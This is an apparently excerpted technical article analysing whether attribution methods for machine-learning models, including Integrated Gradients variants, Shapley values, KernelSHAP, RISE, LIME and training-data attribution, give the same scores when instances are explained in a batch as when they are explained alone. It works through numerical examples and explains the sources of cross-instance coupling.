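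Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, use a different weight. They observe that a model's output often changes sharply on one part of the path and is flat on the rest, and that gradients from the flat part make poor explanations. They therefore multiply each gradient by the rate at which the output changes along the path:

Aᵢ(f, x, b) = (x(i) − b(i)) · ∫₀¹ ∂ᵢf · (df/dα) dα.

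In a batch, df/dα becomes the rate of change of the summed output. For f(u) = u, the instances 1 and 3 score 1 · 1 = 1 and 3 · 3 = 9 when scored separately. In a batch together, the rate is 1 + 3 = 4 for both, so they score 1 · 4 = 4 and 3 · 4 = 12.

The method of Walker and colleagues is neither linear nor complete when the output never falls along the path, although they claim both properties for that case. Doubling f doubles both factors under the integral, so it quadruples the scores. For f(u) = u, the output rises by 0.5 from the baseline 0 to the instance 0.5, but the score is 0.25. Their proof changes the variable of integration from α to the output but keeps the factor x(i) − b(i), where a path integral requires the rate at which the feature changes with the output.

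The failure in batches also defeats the method's purpose. In one of Walker and colleagues' examples, the output rises from 0 to 7.2 in the first fifth of the path, and their sampling algorithm places 31 of its 50 points there. Suppose the output for a second image in the batch changes only near the end of the path. The summed output then gives the late gradients a large weight for both images, even though the first image's output is flat there. The algorithm also moves many of the sample points to the end, because it allocates points by each region's share of the total change.

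None of this affects the method's use on single images. In Walker and colleagues' tests on three image models, it beat Integrated Gradients and three other path methods in all twelve comparisons. An analyst can still process a batch in parallel by taking the gradients for the whole batch from F and then computing the weights for each instance separately. The same approach works for IDGI.

Weighting the gradients along the path preserves batch decomposability if the weights depend only on α. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) averages Integrated Gradients over baselines drawn from the straight path itself. A baseline at position s keeps only the gradients between s and the instance, so the average multiplies the gradient at α by the probability that s is below α. If s is uniformly distributed on the path, that probability is α. The instance (1, 2) then gets the scores (1, 0.5), and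 (3, 1) gets (4.5, 2.25), both alone and in the batch. When a program draws the positions at random, the single-instance and batch computations must use the same draws, as with SmoothGrad.

### Paths that depend on the model

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn define a path from the instance and the baseline alone, while Kapishnikov and colleagues let it depend on the model as well. They found that a straight path can cross regions with large gradients on irrelevant pixels, and designed Guided Integrated Gradients to avoid these regions. At every point, the method moves only the feature with the smallest absolute derivative among those that have not yet reached their values in the instance. If several features tie, it moves them together.

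Each instance in a batch follows the same path as it would alone, with pauses, even though the model for the batch is the sum of all the outputs. The derivatives of instance k depend only on its own features. When the batch path changes one of these features, that feature has the smallest derivative in the whole batch and therefore in instance k. When the path changes a feature of another instance, instance k stays fixed. These pauses do not affect the path integral, which depends only on the route, because a feature adds nothing to its score while it stays fixed.

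For example, let f(u, v) = uv. Its derivative is v with respect to u and u with respect to v. The first instance goes from a baseline of (1, 2) to (2, 4), and the second goes from (10, 20) to (11, 22). In the first instance, v moves first because it has the smaller derivative, 1, and this adds 1 · 2 = 2 to the output. Then u moves with a derivative of 4 and adds 4, so the scores are (4, 2). The second instance gets (22, 20) in the same way. In the batch, the features of the first instance have the smaller derivatives, so they move first, v before u, and the features of the second follow in the same order. The batch scores are (4, 2, 22, 20), which match the scores from the separate instances.

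Guided Integrated Gradients decomposes in this form although it is not linear. Kapishnikov and colleagues leave additivity for further study, but the example shows that it fails. For the first instance, 10v alone gets scores of (0, 20), so additivity would require scores of (4, 22) for uv + 10v. But the extra term raises the derivative with respect to v to 11, so u now moves first and the scores are (2, 24). Batching can't change the scores this way, because the other outputs depend on neither feature of the instance.

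At each step, the published algorithm moves the 10% of features with the smallest absolute derivatives, because moving one pixel at a time would take too long for an image. Applied to the batch-summed model, it would select 10% of all the pixels in the batch, and most of these could come from a few images.

With only two features per instance, a fraction of one half shows the effect. When each instance is explained alone, one feature moves at a time, and the scores are (4, 2) and (22, 20), as before. In the batch, half of the features is two, and the two smallest derivatives both belong to the first instance, so its features move together in a straight line. The second instance's features then do the same. With many small steps, the batch scores approach the Integrated Gradients scores, (3, 3, 21, 21). The published algorithm is therefore not batch decomposable, and taking more steps does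 not make it so.

The algorithm also covers the same total distance, summed over all features, at every step. In the example, each instance has 3 units to travel. With T steps, each step covers 3/T units when an instance is run alone but 6/T for the batch, so each instance gets half as many steps in the batch. This changes only the approximation error, which does shrink with more steps.

Kapishnikov and colleagues point out that a computer cannot run the steps of one path in parallel, because each step needs the gradient from the step before, but it can process independent inputs in parallel. To keep the scores correct, the program must select the smallest 10% within each input. Their variant with anchors forces the path back to the straight line at fixed points. This does not change whether either form has the property, because the anchors of a batch are the anchors of its instances, concatenated.

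### Newer path methods

Sarpong and Commey call Integrated Gradients the most widely used path method, but researchers continue to propose other paths. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) describes several, and the same test applies to them. Blur Integrated Gradients moves from a blurred image to the sharp one. Manifold Integrated Gradients uses a generative model to keep the intermediate images close to real ones. Both decompose if the program blurs or generates each image separately.

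In other methods, the model's gradients determine the path. The IG² path moves toward steeper gradients, and the Adversarial Gradient Integration path passes through adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to change the model's answer. A step along ∇F moves each instance along its own gradient, so such a path can decompose. Scaling the steps by a number computed from the whole batch changes only how finely the computer samples each route. But a shared stopping rule, such as stopping when the summed output reaches some level, may stop an instance earlier or later than it would stop alone, which changes its scores.

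Stick-breaking Path Integration averages over random paths. It decomposes on average if an instance's part of a random batch path has the same distribution as the random path for that instance alone. Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley violates this condition.

In *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), Salek and Enguehard replace the straight path with one that follows a geometry derived from the model. Whether their method has the property depends on how that geometry measures a step through the batch. If the squared length of the step is the sum of the squared lengths for each instance, the shortest path through the batch consists of the instances' own shortest paths. If it is the square of the change in the summed output, the instances interact. For example, if two instances' outputs change by p and q, (p + q)² contains the term 2pq, which depends on both instances.

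*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) presents Reveal-IG, which changes the quantity under the integral from the output at a single point to the expected output over a distribution of inputs. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when the terms are correlated, so Reveal-IG decomposes if the distribution for each instance does not depend on the other instances.

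| Method | Batch decomposable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, gradient times input | Yes | The gradient of F splits by instance |
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | Each instance follows its own straight path |
| SmoothGrad | Yes, with the same noise draws | Each draw is a gradient at a shifted point |
| Grad-CAM | Yes, if it averages within each image | The weight of a map then depends on one image |
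| DeepLIFT, basic rule | Yes, with the same network in the batch | The final addition passes on a multiplier of 1 |
| LRP | Yes, from each instance's own output | Starting from the sum can rescale or erase scores |
| IDGI | No | It divides the total change by the whole batch's squared gradients |
| Integrated Decision Gradients | No | Its weights use the rate of change of the summed output |
| Guided Integrated Gradients, as defined | Yes | Each instance follows its own path with pauses |
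| Guided Integrated Gradients, published algorithm | No | It selects 10% of all features in the batch |
| Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients | Yes, with the same draws | Its weights depend only on the position along the path |
| Reveal-IG | Yes, with a separate distribution for each instance | Expected outputs add up |

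## Do Shapley values and other perturbation methods have the property?

Perturbation methods replace some features with baseline values, run the model again and compare the outputs. They don't need gradients, so they also work on models such as decision trees. Baseline Shapley is one of these methods, and Zhang and colleagues say it doesn't suit batches. They write that their algorithm could also use "attribution methods that only violate batchability, such as Shapley values" if speed mattered less.

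They give neither a proof that Shapley values violate batchability nor a counterexample. Their proposition on Shapley values and its proof cover only the four axioms and fidelity-to-control. The claim of a violation is false for Baseline Shapley, the version they define. Baseline Shapley meets their loose definition, as shown earlier with the linear function made from the separate scores, and it also meets the strict one, with the plain sum of the outputs.

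### Why exact Shapley values decompose

The Shapley value of a feature is the average change in output when that feature switches from its baseline value to its instance value, taken over all orders of switching the features. If feature i belongs to instance k, switching it changes only the output for instance k, so the change in F equals the change in f for that instance. This change depends only on which other features of instance k have already switched.

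In a random order of all n·d features, the d features of instance k are equally likely to appear in any of their d! relative orders, just as shuffling a whole pack of cards also shuffles the hearts. The batch score therefore averages the same jumps over the same orders as the separate score.

In the running example, u₁ comes before v₁ in 12 of the 24 orders, so its score is the average of 0 and 2. This gives 1, the same score as when the instance is alone.

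The same happens in the formula, where the weights change but their totals do not. With two features, the case in which u₁ switches while v₁ is still at its baseline has weight 1/2. With four features, that case covers four sets, depending on whether u₂ and v₂ have switched. Their weights are 1/4, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/12, which also sum to 1/2.

Game theorists have a name for the relation between features of different instances. Besner (2021), in *Disjointly and Jointly Productive Players and the Shapley Value*, calls players i and j "disjointly productive" if neither affects what the other adds to any group. Write v(S) for what a group S earns. The condition is

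v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {j}) = v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

for every group S without i and j. For a batch, v(S) is the change in F when the features in S switch from baseline to instance. Two features of different instances always satisfy the condition, because switching one does not alter the jump from switching the other.

Besner proves that a player's Shapley value stays the same when another player, disjointly productive with the first, leaves the game. An analyst can therefore remove the features of all other instances one at a time, until only instance k is left, without changing the scores of instance k. Besner also calls a player "loyal" to a group if the player is disjointly productive with everyone outside it, and notes that the game within the group then determines the player's payoff. This applies to a batch because every feature is loyal to its own instance.

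The three-step proof leads to the same result, since Baseline Shapley is linear and satisfies the null player axiom, and the Shapley value has the null player out property, a finding Besner credits to *Null players out*. Besner's condition is more direct because it applies to the whole batch-summed model, which the three-step proof first splits into terms. It also includes null player out as a special case, since a player who adds nothing to any group is disjointly productive with every other player.

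Batch decomposability does not require linearity either. One of Besner's examples is a rule that gives each player what they earn alone and divides each group's extra earnings among its members in proportion to c plus the absolute value of what each member earns alone, where c is a positive constant. For f(u, v) = u + uv at the instance (1, 2), with a zero baseline and c = 1, u alone raises the output by 1, v alone leaves it unchanged, and the two together add a further 2. The rule splits this 2 in the ratio 2 to 1, so the scores are (7/3, 2/3). The rule is not additive, but it satisfies Besner's condition, so it is batch decomposable when used as an attribution method.

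### SHAP values and correlated instances

Lundberg and Lee's SHAP values average over the likely values of absent features. They can violate the null player axiom, so the three-step proof does not apply to them.

SHAP values can still decompose. If the analyst treats the instances as independent draws from the data, one applicant's income carries no information about another's. The expected value of F then splits into one term per instance, whichever features are present. Features of different instances are therefore disjointly productive, and each instance gets the same scores in the batch as it does alone.

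The property fails when instances are correlated. Suppose f(u) = u and the two instances are visits by the same patient, with values 1 and 3. Each visit's value is 0 on average, and given one visit's value, the expected value of the other is half of it. The visits score 1 and 3 when explained separately. In the batch, the expected total is 1.5 once the first value is present, 4.5 once the second is present, and 4 once both are. Averaging each visit's contribution over the two orders gives the first visit (1.5 − 0.5)/2 = 0.5 and the second (4.5 + 2.5)/2 = 3.5, so 0.5 of the first visit's credit has moved to the second.

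Sundararajan and Najmi also describe Random Baseline Shapley, which averages Baseline Shapley over baselines drawn at random from the data. Correlation between the baselines of different instances does not affect batch decomposability, because for any one draw, an instance's scores depend only on its own baseline.

### The cost of explaining the sum

Zhang and colleagues may have been thinking of computation time. They use batchability only to speed up their algorithm, but the batch-summed model makes Shapley values far slower to compute.

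Exact enumeration runs the model on every set of switched features. For 10 instances with 10 features each, explaining the instances separately takes 10 · 2¹⁰ = 10,240 runs. The batch-summed model has 100 features, so it needs 2¹⁰⁰ runs, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. At a billion runs per second, this would take about 40 trillion years and return the same 100 scores.

Integrated Gradients works on the summed outputs of a batch because the backward pass still computes a separate derivative for every input. A perturbation method uses only output values. Once these are summed, the method can attribute a change to one instance only by switching that instance's features while holding the other instances fixed.

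The program can avoid this problem by keeping the outputs separate instead of adding them. It switches the same features in every instance at once, such as the age and income of all ten applicants, and reads each of the ten outputs. It then needs only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 runs, each on a batch of ten. Zhang and colleagues point to this option in a footnote, where they call the attribution of different inputs "embarrassingly parallelizable" for almost all methods, meaning that the computations don't depend on one another and can run side by side. Their remark on Shapley values is therefore sound advice about speed, but it is wrong about the property they defined.

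Part of this saving is available even if the program can read only the sum. Besner proves that merging disjointly productive players into one leaves the other players' Shapley values unchanged and gives the merged player the sum of its members' values. The ten applicants' ages are disjointly productive with one another, so we can merge them into a single "age" player, and we can do the same with the ten incomes. This leaves ten players, with 2¹⁰ sets.

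In the running example, merging leaves two players, u and v. The summed output is 0 until both have switched and 11 afterwards, so each scores 5.5. This equals 1 + 4.5, the total for that feature over the two instances. The summed output is enough to compute each feature's total over the batch, but computing the separate scores requires the separate outputs, which are available without extra model runs.

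Besner suggests the same kind of shortcut for single explanations. If some features of a model never interact, removing or merging them reduces the number of sets, which can make an exact calculation possible.

### Sampled estimates

With more than about 20 features, programs estimate Shapley values from a sample. Exact Shapley values decompose over a batch, but whether the estimates do depends on how the program samples.

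Sampling random orders preserves the property. Suppose the program draws the order u₂, v₁, u₁, v₂ in the running example. The summed output goes from 0 to 0, 0, 2 and then 11, so the jumps are 0 for u₂, 0 for v₁, 2 for u₁ and 9 for v₂. The first instance alone would give the same jumps in the order v₁, u₁, and the second would in the order u₂, v₂. The other instance's output cancels within every order, not just on average, so the batch estimates are as accurate as separate ones for a given number of orders.

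They still require more computation, because following one order through the batch-summed model takes 101 runs for the ten applicants, and each run processes all ten rows.

| Computation for 10 instances of 10 features | Runs of the model | Rows processed |
|---|---|---|
| All sets, on the summed output | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.3 × 10³¹ |
| All sets, one instance at a time | 10,240 | 10,240 |
| All sets, ten instances side by side | 1,024 | 10,240 |
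| One random order, on the summed output | 101 | 1,010 |
| One random order, one instance at a time | 110 | 110 |
| One random order, ten instances side by side | 11 | 110 |

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates the scores by regression. For each sampled set of features, the program records the output and a row of ones and zeros that marks which features are present. It then fits a linear function of these marks to the outputs, and the coefficients are the scores. With M features in total, a set of s features has the weight

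(M − 1) / ( C(M, s) · s · (M − s) ),

where C(M, s) is the number of sets of that size. The empty set and the full set have infinite weight, which forces the scores to add up to the whole change in output.

The weights depend on M and therefore on the batch size. A set with one feature has weight 1/2 when M = 2 and 1/4 when M = 4. If the regression covers every set, the attributions still decompose, because Lundberg and Lee prove that it returns the exact Shapley values for any M, and those decompose. But by their estimate the full regression takes on the order of 2ᴹ + M³ operations, so the program has to sample sets for larger inputs.

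With sampling, the other instances in the batch can affect an instance's scores. Suppose that the program draws three sets in the running example: {u₁, u₂}, {u₁, v₂} and {u₂, v₂}. The summed outputs are 0, 0 and 9, and the scores must add up to 11. The only scores for (u₁, v₁, u₂, v₂) that meet these conditions are (−4.5, 6.5, 4.5, 4.5), so the first instance gets (−4.5, 6.5) instead of the correct (1, 1).

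Running the regression on each instance's output separately, with the same three sets, shows where the error comes from. The first instance's output gives u₁ and v₁ scores of 0 and 2, which is ordinary sampling error. The second instance's output adds −4.5 and 4.5 to these scores, although it depends on neither feature. The regression is linear in the outputs for any fixed sample, but with these three sets it violates the null player axiom. When the regression uses all 14 sets between the empty and the full one, the second instance contributes nothing to the scores of u₁ and v₁.

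Sampling only three sets is an extreme case, and a larger sample reduces the error. The error comes only from interactions between features. If the second instance's output were a sum of separate effects, one per feature, the linear fit would reproduce it exactly, and the second instance would not affect the first instance's attributions. Neural networks generally have interactions, and each further instance in the batch adds its own.

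Lundberg and Lee report that, for one input at a time, KernelSHAP needs fewer model evaluations than order sampling for similar accuracy. The ranking could reverse on a batch-summed model, because order sampling cancels the other instances exactly and KernelSHAP's regression does not. An analyst can avoid the problem by applying the same sampled sets to every instance and fitting a separate regression to each instance's outputs. These regressions share the same ones and zeros, so the program does most of the algebra only once.

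### Occlusion and other weighted jumps

Many perturbation methods differ from Baseline Shapley only in how they weight the jumps. Gevaert and Saeys restate a theorem from game theory that a rule satisfying linearity and the null player axiom gives each player a weighted sum of the jumps the player causes by joining each possible group. In a batch, the other instances' outputs cancel in every jump, whatever the weights. Such a method therefore has the property if each group of features within an instance has the same total weight in the batch as it has alone.

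Occlusion, the simplest of these methods, scores a feature by how far the output falls when that feature alone is reset to its baseline value. It puts all its weight on the case where every other feature is present. For the running example's two instances, it gives (2, 2) and (9, 9). In the batch, resetting u₁ lowers the sum from 11 to 9 and resetting u₂ lowers it from 11 to 2, so the scores are (2, 2, 9, 9). Occlusion is batch decomposable, but it is not complete, because each instance's scores here add up to twice its output.

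The Banzhaf value, which weights all groups equally, also has the property, provided that the method uses it for every number of features. If each feature in the batch is present with probability one half, so is each feature of instance k, and every group within the instance is as likely as when the instance is explained alone.

A method with a slightly different weighting fails if it averages the jumps over the cases in which exactly one other feature is present. When the first instance is alone, that other feature must be v₁, so u₁ scores 2. In the batch, it is equally likely to be v₁, u₂ or v₂, and adding u₁ changes the output only when v₁ is present, so u₁ scores 2/3. The method satisfies linearity and the null player axiom but not null player out.

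### RISE

RISE hides random parts of an image and scores each pixel by the average output over the masks that leave it visible. Unlike occlusion, it does not subtract the output with the pixel hidden, so nothing cancels.

In the running example, let each mask keep each feature with probability one half. When u₁ is visible, the first output equals 2 half the time and 0 otherwise, so u₁ scores 1, and so does v₁. The features of the second instance score 4.5 each. In the batch, the scores of u₁ and v₁ also include the average output of the second instance, 9/4, and the scores of u₂ and v₂ include the average output of the first, 2/4. The batch scores are therefore (3.25, 3.25, 5, 5).

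Within one instance, every feature gains the same amount, so a heatmap of a single image keeps its pattern and the ranking of its pixels. But batching distorts comparisons between images. The second instance's features scored 4.5 times as much as the first's when explained separately, but only about 1.5 times as much in the batch.

These figures assume an average over all masks. With a finite sample of masks, the amount that the other images add varies slightly from pixel to pixel, because different masks leave different pixels visible. In a large batch, this variation can change the pixel ranking within an image as well.

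Subtracting the average output over the masks that hide the feature removes the added constant. The scores become (1, 1, 4.5, 4.5), which are the Banzhaf values. A program that reads each image's output separately gets the original RISE scores without this correction.

### LIME

LIME, like KernelSHAP, fits a linear function to the outputs for perturbed inputs. It gives more weight to inputs closer to the instance being explained and, as Lundberg and Lee describe it, adds a penalty on the complexity of the fitted function. Its designers chose the weights and the penalty by judgement, not to satisfy axioms, and both can depend on the whole batch.

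The first case tests only the effect of the weights, with no penalty and every set of features included. If each feature at its baseline value halves an input's weight, the regression gives (4/3, 4/3) for the first instance and (6, 6) for the second. Regression on the batch gives the same scores because the weight of a batch input is the product of one factor per instance, so the regression can treat the instances as independent.

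Now suppose that the weight is 1/4 raised to the proportion of features at baseline. Nothing changes for a single instance with two features, because one feature at baseline is half of them and the weight is still 1/2. In the batch, one feature is a quarter of the total, so the weight is 0.71. The scores fall to about 1.17 for each feature of the first instance and 5.27 for each feature of the second. As the batch grows, they approach 1 and 4.5, because the weighting becomes almost even. Whether LIME decomposes can therefore depend on whether the program sets the range of its weights based on the number of features.

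The penalty can distort the explanations more if it limits how many features receive a score. With a limit of two, each instance keeps both its features when LIME explains it alone. In the batch, the two largest scores belong to u₂ and v₂, so the first instance gets no explanation. Raising the limit in proportion to the number of instances does not always restore the separate results, since instances with large outputs can still receive more than their share of the scores. LIME also samples its perturbed inputs in practice, so interactions in other instances disturb its scores as they disturb KernelSHAP's.

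## When does the output of a batch fail to split by instance?

The proofs above all rely on the fact that each term of the batch-summed model, f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ), depends on the features of only one instance. Such a sum is called separable. When the batch's output is not a separable sum, a sound method still explains that output correctly, but its scores need not match the ones it gives when it explains each instance separately. The output can fail to be a separable sum because the instances' outputs share inputs or weights, because the program combines them by something other than addition, or because the model lets one instance affect another's output.

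### Outputs that share inputs

Suppose two outputs, f₁(u, v) = 3u − 3v and f₂(u, v) = 3v − 3u, depend on the same two features. At (1, 1) with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives (3, −3) for the first output and (−3, 3) for the second. The sum of the two outputs is zero everywhere, so its scores are (0, 0).

By linearity, these zeros are the totals of the separate scores, but the totals don't determine the separate scores. The pairs (5, −5) and (−5, 5) add up to (0, 0), and so do two pairs of zeros. Completeness doesn't help, because both outputs are zero at the instance and at the baseline, so it only requires the scores in each pair to sum to zero.

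Analysts of language models are often in this position. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token's probability depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) adds up the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens to get a single number for the whole answer, then attributes that number to the tokens of the prompt. *ABLE* (2026) does this for each option of a multiple-choice question, using gradient times input.

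The total is the right target for explaining why the model gave the answer as a whole, but it can't show which prompt token led to which answer token. If the word "not" in a prompt raises the log-probability of one answer token by 3 and lowers that of another by 3, the word scores zero even though it affected both. *CAUSE* also adds predictions over the time steps of one event history, and these predictions share inputs in the same way.

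Attributing the sum over answer tokens loses information about the individual predictions. For a prompt of 100 tokens and an answer of 50, attributing each answer token separately gives 5,000 scores for the prompt, plus 1,225 for the effects of earlier answer tokens on later ones. Attributing the total gives 149 scores, one for each token that serves as an input. Only the score of the 49th answer token belongs to a single prediction, because only the 50th token comes after it.

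*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) attributes each generated token separately to all the tokens before it. A program can do this in one batch by giving each answer token its own copy of the preceding text. Copy t contains the prompt and the first t − 1 answer tokens, and the program uses only the log-probability of token t from that copy. The total over the copies is a separable sum, so gradient times input needs only one backward pass. However, for a 100-token prompt and a 50-token answer, the model processes 6,225 tokens instead of 149.

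### Weights and activations

The instances in a batch normally have their own features, but they all use the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training. With a weight w, the running example becomes f(u, v) = w·u²v, where w = 1. The derivative of the output with respect to w is 2 for the instance (1, 2) and 9 for (3, 1). A backward pass from the summed output returns only their sum, 11, though it returns the input derivatives, (4, 1) and (6, 9), separately.

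An activation is a number that the model computes from an instance on the way to its output, such as a = u² here. Each instance has its own activation, 1 for the first and 9 for the second, and the derivatives of the sum with respect to them, 2 and 1, are also separate. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han et al., 2025) distinguishes methods that score input features from methods that score training examples or internal components such as neurons. A gradient-based method that scores a neuron through its activations can process a whole batch and return separate scores, but if it scores the neuron's weights instead, a single pass gives only the total.

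Methods that score training examples usually need a separate weight gradient for each example. The simplest one computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights for a training example and for a test example, and uses their dot product as the score. Suppose two training examples have gradients (3, −3) and (−3, 3), and the test example has (1, 0). The scores are 3 and −3, so the two training examples change the test loss in opposite directions. The gradient of the batch is (0, 0), which would give both examples a score of zero.

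The library combines the gradients of separate instances only at the end of its computation. For a layer that multiplies the activations aₖ of instance k by a weight matrix, the backward pass first finds δₖ, the derivatives of the sum with respect to the layer's outputs for that instance. The derivative with respect to the weight that connects activation j to output i is then δₖ(i)·aₖ(j), and the library adds these products over all instances in one matrix multiplication. A program can skip that addition and keep the products, but it then has to store n gradients instead of one, which is 32 billion numbers for a model with a billion weights and a batch of 32.

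*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) addresses this problem within a single training text, where the gradient of the text's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. Computing a separate gradient for each token would take a lot of computation, but a token's influence requires only the dot product of its gradient with one fixed direction. That dot product is the rate at which the token's log-probability changes as the weights move in that direction. One forward pass gives the log-probabilities of all the tokens, so a program can move the weights slightly and measure every change at once. In the running example, raising w by 0.01 raises the two outputs by 0.02 and 0.09, and dividing by 0.01 gives the derivatives 2 and 9 without separate backward passes.

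*ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows how much memory full separation can take. It expresses the final prediction of a model trained with AdamW, a standard training algorithm, as the prediction before training minus a contribution from every combination of training example, weight and training step, with a further term for weight decay, the algorithm's regular shrinking of the weights. Storing all these contributions takes memory proportional to the product of the numbers of steps, weights, examples and outputs. With 1,000 steps, a million weights, 10,000 examples and 10 outputs, there would be 10¹⁴ contributions, or 400 terabytes at four bytes each. An analyst who wants to know only how much each weight mattered can sum the gradients over the examples first, which reduces the total to 40 gigabytes.

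An example's score depends on the rest of its batch even when its gradient is computed separately. AdamW divides each gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared batch gradients. At the first step, this square root is the absolute value of the current batch gradient. If two examples then have gradients of 3 and −1 for some weight, the batch gradient is 2 and the examples contribute 1.5 and −0.5. Alone, each gradient would be divided by its own absolute value, and the examples would contribute 1 and −1. Eichin and colleagues' decomposition is exact for the actual training run, but it doesn't give what each example would have contributed without the others.

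### Means, maxima and rankings

Many programs return the average over a batch of n instances instead of the sum. Under a linear method, every score is then 1/n of its proper value, and multiplying by n restores it. When the instances differ in length, the correction depends on which average the code takes. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) averages the loss over the tokens of each text, so a token has a weight of 1/10 in a text of 10 tokens and 1/1,000 in a text of 1,000. Averaging over all the tokens in a batch of these two texts would instead give every token a weight of 1/1,010.

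The log-sum-exp function, log(exp(f(x₁)) + … + exp(f(xₙ))), is common in training losses that compare an instance with the rest of its batch. Its gradient for instance k is the instance's own gradient multiplied by

exp(f(xₖ)) / (exp(f(x₁)) + … + exp(f(xₙ))).

In the running example, the outputs are 2 and 9, so these weights are about 0.001 and 0.999. For gradient times input, the analyst can divide each instance's attributions by its weight afterwards. For Integrated Gradients, no single division works in general, because the weights change along the path. At the all-zero baseline, both outputs are zero and both weights are 1/2. The first instance's weight then shrinks as the gap between the outputs grows, so its attributions sum to 0.20 instead of 2.

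A maximum is more extreme, because its gradient goes entirely to the instance with the largest output. In the running example, the second instance has the larger output along the whole path, so the first gets zero attribution.

| Batch output | Integrated Gradients scores for (u₁, v₁, u₂, v₂) |
|---|---|
| Sum | (1.33, 0.67, 6, 3) |
| Mean | (0.67, 0.33, 3, 1.5) |
| Log-sum-exp | (0.13, 0.07, 5.41, 2.70) |
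| Maximum | (0, 0, 6, 3) |

Taking the maximum can change even the leading instance's scores. Suppose f(u) = u, and one instance moves from a baseline of 1 to 2 while another moves from 0 to 3. The first instance has the larger output for the first half of the path, and the second instance has the larger output after that. Integrated Gradients therefore gives them 0.5 and 1.5, half of what each would score alone. Baseline Shapley divides the credit differently. For the maximum in the running example, it gives (0.5, 0.5, 4, 4), because some orders complete the first instance before the second.

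Ranking measures have no per-instance scores to recover. For example, the area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the share of pairs of one positive and one negative instance in which the model gives the positive instance the higher output, with ties counting as half, so a single instance has no AUC. The gradient of AUC can't provide per-instance scores either, because a small change in an output usually leaves the order unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

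Suppose that (3, 1) is positive and (1, 2) is negative. The AUC is 1, compared with 1/2 at the baseline, where the outputs tie. Because the AUC jumps instead of rising smoothly, the computed Integrated Gradients scores are all zero and account for none of the change. Baseline Shapley can handle the jump and gives 3/8 to each feature of the positive instance and −1/8 to each feature of the negative one. But each instance's scores depend on the other instance. If the negative instance were (1, 10), with an output of 10, each feature of the unchanged positive instance would score 1/8 instead of 3/8.

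The sum of output differences over all positive-negative pairs does split by instance. With P positive and N negative instances, each positive output appears N times with a plus sign and each negative output P times with a minus sign. This is a weighted sum of outputs, so a linear method with the property gives each instance its own scores multiplied by N or −P. Smooth substitutes for the AUC pass each difference through a nonlinear function, and the result no longer splits by instance.

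### Models that couple instances

Even when the outputs are summed correctly, they can fail to split by instance if the model computes them from more than one instance. For example, suppose each instance has one feature and the model subtracts the batch mean, so the output for instance k is xₖ minus the average of x₁, …, xₙ. The outputs then add up to zero for every batch, so the batch-summed model is the zero function and all its gradients are zero.

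Subtracting the batch mean from each instance makes every output depend on every instance. For example, if the instances are x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, the mean is 2 and the outputs are −1 and 1. The first output is x₁/2 − x₂/2, so with a zero baseline the two features score (0.5, −1.5) for the first output and (−0.5, 1.5) for the second. These scores cancel when summed, but so do (3, −3) and (−3, 3), so the scores for each output can't be recovered from the sum.

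Explaining each instance alone doesn't reveal coupling through the batch mean. An instance in a batch of one is its own mean, so subtracting the mean makes its output and score zero. The batch scores are also zero, so they match the separate scores even though both are useless. A test for coupling therefore has to change one instance and check whether the outputs of the others change.

During training, batch normalisation, a standard layer in image models, subtracts the batch mean from each internal signal and divides by the batch standard deviation. In evaluation mode, the layer uses fixed averages stored during training, so the instances no longer interact. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives batch normalisation as its example of a computation in which one user's output depends on other users' requests.

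Summing the normalised values directly gives zero gradients, as with plain centring. Real networks apply further nonlinear steps before the sum, so the scores are no longer zero and the error is harder to notice. For example, normalising the instances 1, 2 and 6 gives −0.93, −0.46 and 1.39, so only the third instance has a positive output after a ReLU. But the derivatives of the summed outputs with respect to the three instances are 0.044, −0.055 and 0.011. The first instance's own output is zero, yet its derivative is four times as large as the third's, because changing the first instance changes the mean and standard deviation used to normalise the third.

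Some mixture-of-experts models couple instances in a way that doesn't show up in gradients. In these models, a router sends each token to one or a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Some designs limit how many tokens an expert can process per batch, and any further tokens skip it unchanged. Suppose an expert doubles its input and has room for one token, and two single-token instances with values 1 and 3 are both routed to it. If the first gets the place, the outputs are 2 and 3, but the second instance run alone would give 6. Gradient times input gives (2, 3) for the batch and 2 and 6 for the separate runs. The derivative of the second output with respect to the first instance is zero because a small change in the first instance doesn't normally alter the routing, even though removing that instance would double the second output.

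The analyst's choices can also cause the coupling. If she uses the batch mean as the baseline, the method may still be batch decomposable, because the definition takes the baselines as given, but an instance's scores will depend on the other instances in the batch. With f(u) = u, the instance 1 scores −1 in a batch with 3, where the baseline is 2, and −2 in a batch with 5, where the baseline is 3. Computing the mean once from a fixed dataset removes this dependence.

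### Arithmetic that depends on the batch

A model whose equations treat each instance separately can still return slightly different numbers in different batches. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum affects its result. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A graphics processor splits a long sum into blocks and adds them in parallel. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the batch size affects how the processor's programs, called kernels, split the sum.

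*God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) defines a computation as batch invariant if an instance's output is identical in every bit regardless of the batch's size, the other instances in it, and the instance's position. Batch invariance is a property of the code that runs a model, whereas batch decomposability is a property of an attribution method, and proofs of it assume exact arithmetic.

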